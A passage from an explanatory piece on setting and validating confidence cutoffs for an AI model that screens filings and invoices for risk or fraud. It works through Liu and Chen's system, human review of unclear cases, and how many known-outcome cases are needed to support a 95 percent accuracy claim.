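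Liu and Chen's system shows how much work it can take to set a cutoff, even under better conditions and for the easier question of whether a filing contains evidence of risk. They calculated a score from the model's token probabilities instead of using a number the model wrote, adjusted it on a separate set of filings, and sent unclear cases to a person. The system decided 258 of 310 test filings by itself and was right about all 182 that it cleared. The published error rate of 1.9 percent implies five mistakes, all among the 76 filings it flagged, so about 93 percent of those flags were right. Liu and Chen had also planned to certify a limit on the error rate, but didn't because the evidence wasn't strong enough.

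A company that wants to test its own cutoff needs many cases whose outcomes are known. If reports above the cutoff were right exactly 95 percent of the time, 59 correct reports in a row would happen about one time in 20. A shorter run is weak evidence that the true figure is higher than 95 percent, and a single false report means the company needs more cases. If one set of invoices in a hundred is fraudulent and the model catches 80 percent of those, it would have to screen about 7,400 sets to produce 59 correct reports. The company would then have to establish what happened in each reported case and audit a random sample of the cases below the cutoff to estimate how many frauds the rule missed.
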